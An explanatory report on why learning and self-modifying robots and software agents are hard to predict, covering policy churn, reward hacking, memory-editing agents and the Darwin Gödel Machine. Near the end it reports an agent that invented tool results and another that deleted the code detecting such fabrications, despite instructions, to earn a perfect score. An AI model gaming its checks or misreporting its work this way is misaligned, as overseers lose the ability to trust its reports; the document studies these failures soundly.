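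It helps to tell a user that an update is coming, even without telling her what it does. She might lower her prediction from 0.9 to 0.75. If the rate then falls to 60%, she scores −0.727, which is 0.257 better than if she had stayed at 0.9. If nothing changes, she scores −0.398, which is only 0.072 worse than if she had stayed. To get closer to −0.673, someone would have to forecast the effects of the learning itself.

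Pagliarani and colleagues worry most about the user whose confidence has grown through many uneventful handovers. Her understanding of the robot may date from the first demonstration, even though its policy has since changed and its hardware has worn. They point out that single-session studies can't detect this mismatch.

### Actions, outcomes and limits

So far, the predictions have mostly been of single actions. An observer may care more about an outcome, such as whether the shirt gets folded, or about a limit, such as the arm never entering the space above an occupied chair. An update can make the owner's predictions of the robot's actions unreliable while her predictions of outcomes and limits still hold, as with Miller's plays.

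Average accuracy is a useful measure for predictions about outcomes. If the robot folds 97 shirts in 100 properly, the owner can plan around the other three. But a prediction that the robot will stay within a limit covers every moment of use, so a single exception refutes it. If the arm enters the forbidden space once in 10,000 folds on average, someone who predicts "not this time" will be right 99.99% of the time, yet the chance of at least one violation over 10,000 folds is about 63%. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives a violation a probability of zero and then sees one scores minus infinity.

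People can often know a system's limits while knowing little about what it will do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine every move the program might make, but she knows it won't knock over the board, because it has no arm. A household robot does have one, so someone has to establish its limits in another way, for example with a safety filter that blocks forbidden movements.

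### Deep Blue and the better player

In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky makes a general argument that people can't predict each action of a system more capable than they are. He named the problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who met a version of it when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Vinge's editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

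If one of Deep Blue's programmers could predict its move in every position, she could play those moves herself and play as well as Deep Blue. None of the programmers could play that well, so none of them could predict its move in every position.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is limited in three ways. It rules out predicting the exact move in every position, but a programmer could still guess many moves, such as when only one recapture makes sense. It also applies only to prediction without a machine's help, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes explicit, and a programmer might get the move in advance by running a second copy of the program. It fails in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

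Above all, the system has to be better than the observer at the task, and the laundry robot probably isn't. If its owner can't predict which sleeve it will take, the likely reasons are randomness, an update or some quirk of its training, none of which makes it better at folding than she is. Superior skill would be a further obstacle to prediction.

According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Deep Blue's programmers gave up predicting how it would reply to a particular attack on its king, but had justified confidence that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer becomes less sure of a system's exact actions and more sure of where they will lead as the system becomes more capable.

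A thought experiment shows that someone can have the same expectations of two machines' actions and still expect different outcomes. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a chess player writes down how probable she thinks each option is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her expectations for each move are the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought very unlikely, she concludes that it has seen something she missed and that her position is worse than she believed. She would take the same move from RandomBlue as a blunder. Similarly, when a newly updated robot does something strange with a sleeve, whether its owner should read the movement as an improvement or a fault depends on what she already believes about the robot's competence.

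Confidence in an outcome therefore needs its own grounds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea how her aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that it is very safe. They want a way to tell such hope from a trustworthy assurance, meaning a procedure that classifies a system as safe only if it is. Deep Blue's programmers had unusually good grounds for confidence because they knew how it chose its moves, and the rules of chess settle which moves are legal and what counts as winning.

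Much the same reasoning about Deep Blue's design was available before both of its matches against Kasparov. That reasoning supported the belief that the program would try to win, but observers needed results to tell whether it would succeed. According to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov won the first match, in 1996, by 4–2.

Predictions about a robot that learns in a home have weaker grounds on every count. Training sets the robot's weights, so nobody wrote down how it chooses its movements. A fold is good if a person marks it as good, and no rulebook lists everything that can happen in a home. Most of the justification for a prediction therefore has to come from tests, which describe only the version tested.

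### Forecasting a model that stays the same

The observer can also be a machine. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, June 2026) trained neural networks to forecast the behaviour of large reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. That text often omits what influenced the answer, so the networks learned to forecast from examples instead of relying on the text as an explanation.

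The forecasters receive one run of the target model, with its question, reasoning and answer. One task, rerun consistency, is to estimate the chance that another run on the same question would give the same answer. To get the true values, the experimenters ran each question ten times. If seven runs give the same answer, the true value for each of those seven is 6/9, or 0.67, because six of the other nine runs match it. The other task, counterfactual sensitivity, is to estimate how much the chance of that answer would fall if one part of the question, such as a piece of evidence, were removed. This took ten more runs for every part removed.

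Each forecaster begins as a copy of the target model and learns to output a number instead of text. Levy and colleagues compared these forecasters with two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were given the same run but had no special training. They also tried predicting from simple signals inside the target model, using the probability it gave its own answer for reruns and its attention to each part of the question for removals. The questions covered fact-checking, logic and mathematical word problems, though the smaller target model, Qwen3.5-2B, was not tested on the mathematics. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the forecaster put all the cases in the right order and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

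| Forecaster | Reruns, OLMo-3-7B | Removals, OLMo-3-7B | Reruns, Qwen3.5-2B | Removals, Qwen3.5-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained forecaster | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.690 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.672 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| Internal signal | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.206 | 0.016 |

The trained forecasters scored highest in every column, using less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power, but their lead varied. It was small for removals on OLMo, and for reruns on the fact-checking questions Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better, at 0.607 against 0.580. For reruns on the mathematical problems, the trained forecaster scored only 0.140. Without the reasoning text, the score for reruns fell from 0.568 to 0.316, but the score for removals hardly changed, from 0.723 to 0.714.

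OLMo did poorly when the experimenters asked it to read its own run and forecast its own reruns, scoring between −0.025 and 0.159 depending on how they posed the question. Robots that answer "what would you do if" questions by introspection may also predict themselves poorly, although a 7-billion-parameter text model is weak evidence about them.

The target model stayed fixed throughout. The true values came from querying one set of weights, and the forecaster started as a copy of those weights. Updating the target would make both the true values and the forecaster out of date, and Levy and colleagues didn't test what happens then. In their closest test, they changed the type of question instead. A forecaster trained on fact-checking and mathematics scored 0.005 for reruns on the logic questions, no better than guessing, but rose to 0.438 after further training on logic.

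Training a forecaster took up to 24 hours on four high-end processors, not counting the time needed to query the target. Cursor replaces its code-completion model every two hours or less, so a forecaster built from scratch would apply to a version that users no longer had. Quickly adjusting the previous forecaster might be enough, but somebody would first have to query the new version, so the forecast would still come after the update.

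## How reinforcement learning makes behaviour harder to anticipate

An outdated forecast of a robot's behaviour does little harm if later updates hardly changed that behaviour. Engineers can make each change to the robot's weights as small as they like, but whether people can keep up depends on how much those small changes alter what the robot does.

### Close calls

A delivery robot reaches a fork in a corridor. For each direction it stores a value, the reward it expects from going that way, and it takes the direction with the higher value. Left stands at 1.00 and right at 0.98. After each trip the robot moves the value of the direction it took a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

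new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

One morning a trolley blocks the left-hand corridor, and the reward for the trip is only 0.5. The robot's estimated value for turning left falls to 1.00 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 1.00) = 0.95. This is below the 0.98 for turning right, so the robot turns right on the next trip.

This program contains no randomness and would fit on a page. Someone who had read every line and knew both values could work out beforehand that any reward below 0.80 would cause the switch. But the code contains nothing about trolleys, so to predict on Monday which way the robot will turn on Tuesday, she would have to predict what happens in the corridor. A colleague who has only watched the robot can predict even less, because a hundred left turns look the same whether the value of turning right is 0.98 or 0.20.

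The action gap is the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions. If the value of going right had been 0.70, the robot would have needed nine consecutive trips returning 0.5 before it changed direction. A maker who displayed the gap would at least warn people which of the robot's habits could easily change.

Many policies choose actions at random but favour those with higher values, which makes the switch less abrupt. In a Boltzmann policy, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value ÷ temperature). At a temperature of 0.1, the trolley lowers the chance of a left turn from 55% to 43%. At 0.01, it lowers it from 88% to 5%. The change is smaller at the higher temperature only because the robot was already turning left only about half the time.

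### Updates that spill over

The corridor robot keeps a separate number for every choice, so the trolley affects its behaviour at only one fork. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation. This lets it handle a shirt it has never seen, but training on one situation also changes its output in others, a side effect researchers call churn.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula. After an update on situation s, the value in some other situation s̄ changes by

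learning rate × (gradient at s̄ · gradient at s) × error at s

A gradient lists how strongly the output depends on each weight, so the product in brackets measures how much the two situations rely on the same weights. If the product is zero, learning about the fork doesn't change behaviour in the kitchen, but in a large network it is seldom zero.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a learning update changes an agent's preferred action. They trained agents on 15 Atari video games with two versions of DQN, a method that estimates a value for every action and normally takes the one with the highest value. After an update, the highest-valued action had changed in about 9% of situations drawn from the agent's stored experience with one agent and 6% with the other, even though the first agent learned from only 32 moments of play per update.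 Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times.

Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change an agent's preferred action in 10% of situations. Their median answer was 1,000, far more than the measured figure of about one.

They then tried to find the cause by elimination. Churn stayed high when they kept the training data constant, and when they replaced the moving learning targets with records of the rewards that followed. Swaps between equivalent buttons did not explain it either. Churn fell substantially with a method that widens action gaps, as the corridor example would suggest, and fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear formula. Their best explanation is that the updates are very noisy and each one can affect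 the network's output in every situation.

Much of this churn does not lower the score. In Pong, the preferred action kept changing in about 5% of situations per update after the agent's play had stopped improving and was arguably perfect. Many Pong positions allow several equally good moves, so an agent can keep switching among them and still win. This makes the paddle's next movement hard to predict even when the result is easy to predict. For a person standing next to a robot arm, the arm's next movement may matter more than whether it completes its task.

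Robots seldom run DQN, and Schaul and colleagues suspected that methods with a separate policy network might churn less. Tang and Berseth tested PPO, TD3 and SAC, three such methods common in robotics research, on simulated bodies and found churn in all of them. They also found that churn compounds, because churn in the values misdirects the next change to the policy, and churn in the policy then distorts the next estimate of the values. Adding a penalty for changes outside the current training batch reduced churn and usually improved learning. With a network four times the usual width, the penalty raised PPO's average score on a simulated four-legged walker from about 3,014 to 4,917.

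Policies can stabilise as training progresses on a single, unchanging task. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes this pattern, and churn fell late in training for one of Schaul's two agents. However, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, trained agents on sequences of tasks and found that churn got worse as the tasks went by. The gradients for different situations grew more alike, so learning from one situation increasingly affected behaviour in others, and the agents also became slower to learn anything new. Penalising churn helped in most of their 24 simulated settings. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* describes another remedy, building a fixed pathway into the network beside the one that learns. A household robot's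 work is more like a sequence of tasks than a single, unchanging one, so the robot could be less predictable in its tenth year than in its first.

Spillover can also make a robot worse at its job. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) gives a worked example in which an agent moves through a set of rooms, and the best route runs through the bottom one. An agent trained with ordinary PPO learned to avoid that room because its value network generalised badly and misjudged the value of places there. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the best route.

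Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such setbacks happen. They trained PPO 30 times on each of seven simulated control tasks and scored the successive policies on 500 fixed starting positions. Their measure of degradation is 0 when the latest policy is the best so far and 1 when it has fallen back to the run's average or below. The median was 0.02 for landing a spacecraft and 0.44 for a two-legged walker, so the walker's newest policy had typically lost almost half of the best policy's lead over the average. Harder simulations tended to show more degradation.

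Even if a robot's performance is improving overall, we can't reliably predict that any particular update will improve it. A maker who releases frozen policies can get round this by testing policies during training and releasing the best one. Echevarrieta and colleagues ran such tests separately from the learning, using about a fifth of the resources that the learning took. Where degradation was high, the policy they kept beat the latest one every time. A robot that learns continually can't use this method, because it always runs its latest policy.

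### Exploration and luck

After the trolley, the corridor robot's value for left stays at 0.95. If right keeps returning about 0.98, the robot will never go left again, even though left returns 1.00 on every ordinary day. Designers prevent this by making the robot try actions it does not currently rate highest.

The simplest way to explore is to pick a random action with some small probability. At 1%, the setting in Schaul's baseline, a fold of 3,000 steps would include about 30 random actions. For continuous actions, such as joint movements, the method in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds random noise to each component of the action and trims the result to the permitted range. An observer can allow for this because the designers know how large the noise is. The results of exploration are harder to allow for, because the robot tries an action when its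 value is uncertain, and the policy changes if the action turns out well.

Churn, the rapid change in which actions an agent prefers, seems to provide some of the same exploration as random actions. When Schaul and colleagues switched off random actions, their agents still learned well in many games, because their preferred actions changed fast enough to give them varied experience. When they also removed churn from the agents' behaviour, by having them act on an old copy of the network, performance collapsed in most games. An engineer who suppresses churn for the sake of people nearby may therefore have to add some exploration back.

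Most of the benefit remained when the acting copy changed only about once every 1,000 updates. This is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that a robot could learn constantly in the background while acting on a policy that stays fixed for a while. In the Atari set-up, though, 1,000 updates correspond to less than five minutes of play at normal speed.

Chance also affects training before the robot has done anything. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines the initial weights, the order of the data and the exploratory noise. Henderson and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that results in reinforcement learning depend strongly on the seed. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) found that the problem persists with newer algorithms. They ran each method with ten seeds on 18 simulated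 control tasks. The scores were high, but the policies differed greatly from one run to the next. Three policies trained with nothing changed but the seed all learned to make the same simulated cheetah run, but one started with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

An engineer can repeat a simulated training run by reusing its random seed, but she can't repeat the training of a robot that learned in somebody's kitchen, because the spills and interruptions won't recur in the same order. If the maker retrains a laundry robot from scratch with the same reward, the new version may fold equally well but have none of the habits its owner had learned to expect. Safety test results from one training run may also not hold for another that scored just as well.

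Hussing and colleagues also found a partial remedy, based on the temperature of a Boltzmann policy. If two runs' values for each action in a situation differ by at most d, and both runs use a temperature of at least d/κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies there is at most 2κ, where the engineer chooses κ. Because the values from other runs aren't available during training, their method trains two value networks side by side and uses the difference between them in place of the difference between runs. It cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold. At the strictest setting, it reduced performance by about 5% with one base algorithm and over 10% with the other, and learning was slower. On tasks with many joints, the divergence often stayed above 1, which Hussing and colleagues consider an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps.

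The method makes separate training runs resemble one another. That would help an owner whose robot is retrained, but it does not stop a robot's behaviour from changing over a week as it keeps learning.

### Where the next lesson comes from

The corridor robot turned right because of one trolley, and then collected experience only of the right-hand corridor. In supervised learning, by contrast, the model's errors don't change the training examples. Two robots with identical code and values could start to behave differently after a single delivery, and each would then gather evidence mostly about its own choice.

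Predicting what the robot will learn therefore requires predicting where it will go, which depends on what it learns. This loop can also stabilise learning, because a robot that overrates an action soon tries it and discovers the error. Schaul and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers kept training a copy of a good policy on data from the original. Because the copy could not test its own mistakes, it became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

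People complicate reinforcement learning because they learn too. In ordinary reinforcement learning theory, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching situation s′ after action a in situation s is fixed. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that it stops being fixed once a system is in use, because people, institutions and other algorithms adjust to the system's policy. They write P_π(s′ | s, a), where the subscript shows that the probability depends on the policy π.

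A hallway robot might start out passing people on the left and right equally often. By luck it passes on the left a few more times in the first week, and some of the staff begin to leave that side free. Passing on the left now goes more smoothly and earns more reward, so the robot does it more, and the rest of the staff start leaving the left side free too. In an identical building, the robot could happen to pass more often on the right in the first week and end up favouring that side. An engineer simulating the robot's learning would miss this effect, even with a good model of the robot, if she assumed that people still walked as they had the month before.

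The evidence in Trivedi and colleagues' position paper comes from outside robotics. They cite pilots who lose flying skills by relying on autopilot, and pricing algorithms that arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also point out that a company can change a model within days, while habits and rules take weeks to years to change. If the hallway robot updates every night, the staff may still be adjusting to last week's version.

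Mutual adaptation can also make a robot more predictable. Once everyone in the building keeps to one side, the robot is easier to predict than it was on its first day, and each smooth encounter strengthens the convention. Trivedi and colleagues think the general kind of response is predictable, though its details are uncertain. In the first week, it is fairly safe to predict that some convention will form, but hard to predict which side it will favour.

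### Rewards that a robot meets in the wrong way

Reinforcement learning trains a robot to increase its reward, which is only a measurement of what the designers wanted. People who know the robot's purpose tend to predict that it will fulfil it, so they can miss behaviour that earns reward without doing so. For example, if the person who scores a laundry robot's folds never looks underneath, a shirt with a crumpled sleeve tucked there earns as much as a perfectly folded one, and more if it takes fewer steps.

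In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, people watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which looked more like grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

Hussing and colleagues produced a related failure in 2026 in a small problem where the policy exploited an error in the estimated reward instead of a loophole in the real one. The agent chooses a number between −5 and 5, and the reward has peaks at −2 and 2. The training data covered only choices between −3 and 0, and the value network overestimated the reward elsewhere. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy stayed near the data and found the peak at −2. At 0.15, it started out broader, so the overestimates entered the calculation. The estimates then kept rising, and the policy drifted towards higher numbers, past any real reward.

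The reward was the same in both runs, and few people would have expected so much to depend on whether a setting was 0.1 or 0.15. Hussing and colleagues had deliberately prevented the agent from collecting new data. A robot learning on the job would eventually try the overrated action and discover the mistake, but it would do so with people around.

An observer who tries to predict a robot's behaviour from its reward has to think of every way to score well, including ways the designers missed. A robot that keeps exploring may find one of these months after everyone has stopped watching closely. If its policy is frozen, the robot can't later learn to exploit a loophole it didn't find in training.

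### Can small updates keep behaviour predictable?

Engineers can address much of this by limiting how much each update changes the policy, which they already do for other reasons. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that too large a step can make performance collapse, so trust-region methods restrict how much any update may change the policy. PPO is a simpler method with the same aim. It clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so that moving the ratio far from 1 brings no further gain in the training objective.

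Suppose an engineer could guarantee that, in every situation, the divergence between the old and new policies is at most 0.01 nats in either direction. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.) Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on probabilities. If the divergence is D, no event's probability can change by more than √(D/2), and

√(0.01/2) ≈ 0.071

So one update changes the probability of any action, in any situation, by at most about 7 percentage points. That is a strong assurance for a person who wants to know what the robot will do the morning after the update.

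The limit on each update gives less assurance as updates accumulate. After fifteen updates, the limits add up to 106 percentage points, so they no longer rule out any change in an action's probability. The largest changes happen when every update pushes in the same direction. Random updates partly cancel, but learning often does push in one direction for a while. Eight permitted updates in a row can raise an action's probability from 50% to about 95%. Five can lower the hallway robot's probability of passing on the left from 90% to about 62%, which is nearly all of the change that surprised its user.

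The assurance also weakens within a single episode. Along a sequence of decisions the divergences add, so for 100 decisions the total can reach 100 × 0.01 = 1 nat, and Pinsker's inequality gives

√(1/2) ≈ 0.71

One update can therefore shift the probability of an outcome by up to about 71 percentage points when that outcome depends on the whole episode. *Critical-State RL* (2026) studies language models that use software tools over many turns. It uses the same two steps to bound how far a whole run can drift when training alters choices it didn't target.

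An update can produce much of the shift that the upper bound allows. Suppose the robot passes 100 people in a day, independently, and an update raises its chance of passing each on the left from 50% to 57%, which is within the limit. The chance that it passes at least 54 on the left then rises from about 24% to about 76%, though nobody would notice the difference in one encounter. The laundry robot takes about 3,000 steps to fold a shirt, so the limit on each step barely restricts the fold as a whole.

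Rare events are even harder to anticipate. A change within the same 0.01 nats could raise the chance of a dangerous movement at each decision from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 270. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 decisions would then rise from 1% to about 31%.

All these figures depend on the limit holding in every situation, which PPO does not ensure. Tang and Berseth point out that its clipping applies to the situations in the current training batch. Churn can push the policy past the limit in other situations, including those covered by earlier batches, and the procedure would not detect it. Their penalty makes exceeding the limit less likely but does not rule it out.

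Limiting the size of each update still helps. Outdated knowledge worsens the hallway user's predictions by the divergence between the new policy and the old, so an update that respects the limit worsens them by at most 0.01 per encounter instead of 0.311, and she can keep using what she knows for a while. Small updates also give people time to notice changes. If the maker tests the robot's habits after every third update, the probability of any single choice can have changed by no more than about 21 percentage points since the last test, and the tests will reveal a steady drift before it has gone very far.

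Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by measuring the limit from a fixed point. Hussing and colleagues describe a standard form of training that subtracts a penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy. The penalty only discourages straying. If an engineer instead enforced a strict limit of 0.01 nats from that reference in every situation, the probability of any one choice would differ by at most about 14 percentage points between any two versions of the robot, however many updates apart. PARTS applies a similar idea by making bounded corrections to a frozen policy. The owner could learn the reference policy once and rely on it for years, though the 100-decision problem would remain, and the robot could never learn to behave very differently from how it did on the day it arrived.

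## When a system rewrites its own code

An engineer can keep a robot close to a reference policy only if the program that enforces the limit stays the same. A robot that modifies itself could rewrite that program. It could also change its tools, its memory, the tests it uses to judge new versions of itself, and its rule for choosing which changes to adopt.

### What each kind of change leaves standing

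The owner of the laundry robot has spent three months learning what to expect from it. The table lists five changes, ordered roughly by how many of her long-range expectations still hold after each one.

| What the robot changes | Example | What she can still predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | It stores a note that silk slips out of the gripper | Its behaviour whenever it doesn't consult the note |
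| Tools | It writes itself a routine for folding with one arm | How it uses its old routines, but no longer what it is unable to do |
| Program | It rewrites the code that decides when to pause for people | Limits that something outside the program enforces, such as the top speed of the motors |
| Tests | It changes how it scores a fold | Its behaviour today, but a good score no longer tells her what it used to |
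| Rule of change | It stops waiting for her approval before it adopts an edit | Its behaviour until the next edit |

Which edits harm her predictions most depends on how far ahead she is looking. On the day the robot changes its tests or its rule of change, it folds exactly as it did before, so these edits do less immediate harm than a new tool would. Over a year they could do the most harm, because every later edit depends on them.

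It also matters whether a change lasts. *HELIX* (2026), which describes a system that improves a language model together with the software around it, examines which parts of a system's state carry over into the next round. A routine that the robot writes for one awkward duvet cover and then deletes has no effect on tomorrow's forecast of its behavior.

Most evidence on self-modification comes from software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. The software that connects such a model to its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness. In most of these experiments, the harness changes while the model's weights stay frozen.

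### Agents that edit only their memory

Memory comes first in the table because the effects of a note seem easy to contain. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do tasks on websites and write notes for themselves after each one. These agents edit their memory, not their code. One method, Agent Workflow Memory, turns successful attempts into short recipes and shows the agent all of them in every later task. The other, ReasoningBank, draws general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves only those that seem relevant.

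The experimenters ran each method three times with identical settings on twelve groups of tasks, such as shopping, maps and customer service. This gave 24 comparisons with the same agent without memory. The success rate varied more from run to run with memory in 17 of them, and its standard deviation rose by more than half in 11. On the map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points with ReasoningBank.

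An agent without memory also has good and bad runs, because the language model chooses its words partly at random, but it starts every task afresh. With memory, the effects of early luck can build up over later tasks. On the map tasks, the website sometimes failed to show a route, and in some runs the agent instead used the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. Some of these estimates passed, so the agent recorded the trick as a lesson. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent used the trick afterwards.

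An increase in 17 of 24 comparisons is only moderate evidence that memory increases variance. A fair coin gives at least 17 heads in 24 tosses about 3% of the time, and the comparisons aren't independent, since both methods share a baseline. When Ye and colleagues tried ReasoningBank with two other language models, variance rose in 7 of 12 cases with one and 5 of 12 with the other, and the total of 12 in 24 is what chance would give. Variance rose in 10 of 16 cases with a third method that let the agent rewrite files containing its own instructions and skills.

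Task order had a clearer effect. The standard order of WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, happens to start with easy ones. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain of 1.5 points that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). When the experimenters shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory lost 0.7 points in the standard order and at least 5 in each shuffled one. The two other language models also fell below their baselines when the tasks were shuffled. But on a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank produced a small gain in every order.

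Some of the harm came from notes that were sensible in general but useless on these websites. The agent reminded itself to use programming interfaces when it had only a browser, and to ask the user for confirmation when there was no user to reply. The experimenters then gave the note-writing step the grading criteria, the website's error messages and a statement of what the agent could and couldn't do. This recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but they don't know what caused the rest.

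A household won't give its robot laundry in order of difficulty over the first year, so two robots with the same memory software could end up with different skills. Unlike changes to a robot's weights, the notes these robots write are in plain language, so anyone can read them. But there may be very many notes, and Ye and colleagues checked only some of those their agents wrote.

### The Gödel machine: no rewrite without a proof

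Memory edits caused trouble partly because nothing checked them before the agent relied on them. The strictest check anyone has proposed is mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it proves that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas can refer to themselves.

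The machine starts with an ordinary policy, which could be a reinforcement learning program, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms. These describe its hardware, its initial software, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

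Here, s is the machine's complete internal state, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each time step, and T is the end of the machine's life. The machine rewrites its code as follows.

1. The proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs, giving more running time to the simpler ones.
2. One of these programs proposes a piece of code, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite the machine.
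3. It builds a proof line by line. Each new line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has observed about its own state, so an invalid step can't get in.
4. A checking routine looks at the last line for the "target theorem", which states that at some time t₁ the utility of switching is greater than the utility of not switching.
5. If t₁ hasn't passed, the machine runs *switchprog* at that time. This can replace the policy, the proof searcher or both.

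Schmidhuber's main theorem shows that each rewrite by a machine like this is globally optimal, in the sense that the machine won't adopt a small improvement when waiting for a better one would have higher utility. "Not switching" means continuing the search and adopting whatever it finds later, so the utility of not switching already includes every better rewrite the search would turn up. A proof that switching is better than not switching is therefore also a proof that it is better than waiting.

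Some proofs could be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that switching is better without calculating the utility of switching or of keeping the old code.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and its practical value depends on whether they are true. If an axiom misdescribes how the household behaves, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful and still be wrong about the actual house. Designers can make the axioms about the environment looser and therefore safer, but the machine can then prove less. Gödel's own results also imply that some useful rewrites have no proof, and the machine has to ignore those. (Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem add further difficulties, which belong to the question of whether prediction is impossible in principle.)

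Schmidhuber isn't troubled by unprovable improvements, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This seems wrong about engineering, where people adopt unproved improvements all the time because they did well in tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that gains a seemingly helpful tool for running tests. Whether the tool actually helps depends on how the underlying model was trained, and nobody knows how to prove anything about that. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until capable language-model agents arrived, and the later systems it lists include one that replaces the proof with tests.

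If the owner of a working Gödel machine trusted its axioms, she could be confident that each rewrite would raise expected reward, much as Deep Blue's programmers were confident that its moves would tend towards a win. But she couldn't predict which rewrite would come next, when it would come, or how the robot would move afterwards. In a real kitchen the machine would probably never find a proof, so it would keep its original code.

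The machine's utility function is part of the software it can rewrite, so its goal could change too. But the target theorem always uses the utility function in force at the time, so the machine judges any such change by its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of agents. An agent won't change its utility function if it judges the future by its current one and takes the effects of self-modification into account. An agent built to maximise its utility reading at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to tamper with it. Both results assume that the agent already knows what its modifications will do.

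### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code without requiring a proof that each change is beneficial. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent's harness is a set of code files, so improving it is also a coding task.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of the agents kept so far. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests this child on a coding benchmark, starting with ten tasks and adding more if the child does well. It keeps any child that runs and can still edit code.

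After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which involve changing real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added finer editing tools to their own code, along with a step that makes several attempts and chooses the best. These features also helped when the experimenters swapped in other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

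An agent in the archive may be worse than its parent. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues want such detours because a worse version may lead to a better one later. When they made the system always build on its latest version, it improved less. Allowing detours is a good way to search in a sandbox but a bad way to update a robot in somebody's home, where the owner would have to live with the worse versions.

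In a separate run, the Darwin Gödel Machine met its target without doing the task. In long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The experimenters asked the system to fix this. Their code inserted special markers in the log whenever a tool actually ran, and counted a fabrication whenever those markers appeared in the model's own text. The score rose to 2.

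One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, by improving its logging and filtering out invented results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that produced the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model still made up tool results. The experimenters had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

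The simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a camera also earned a good score without doing its task, but it did not tamper with the camera. This agent disabled part of the system that measured its performance, which it could do because that part was in its own code. Anyone who used the score to predict behaviour would have placed the most trust in the agent that scored 2.0.

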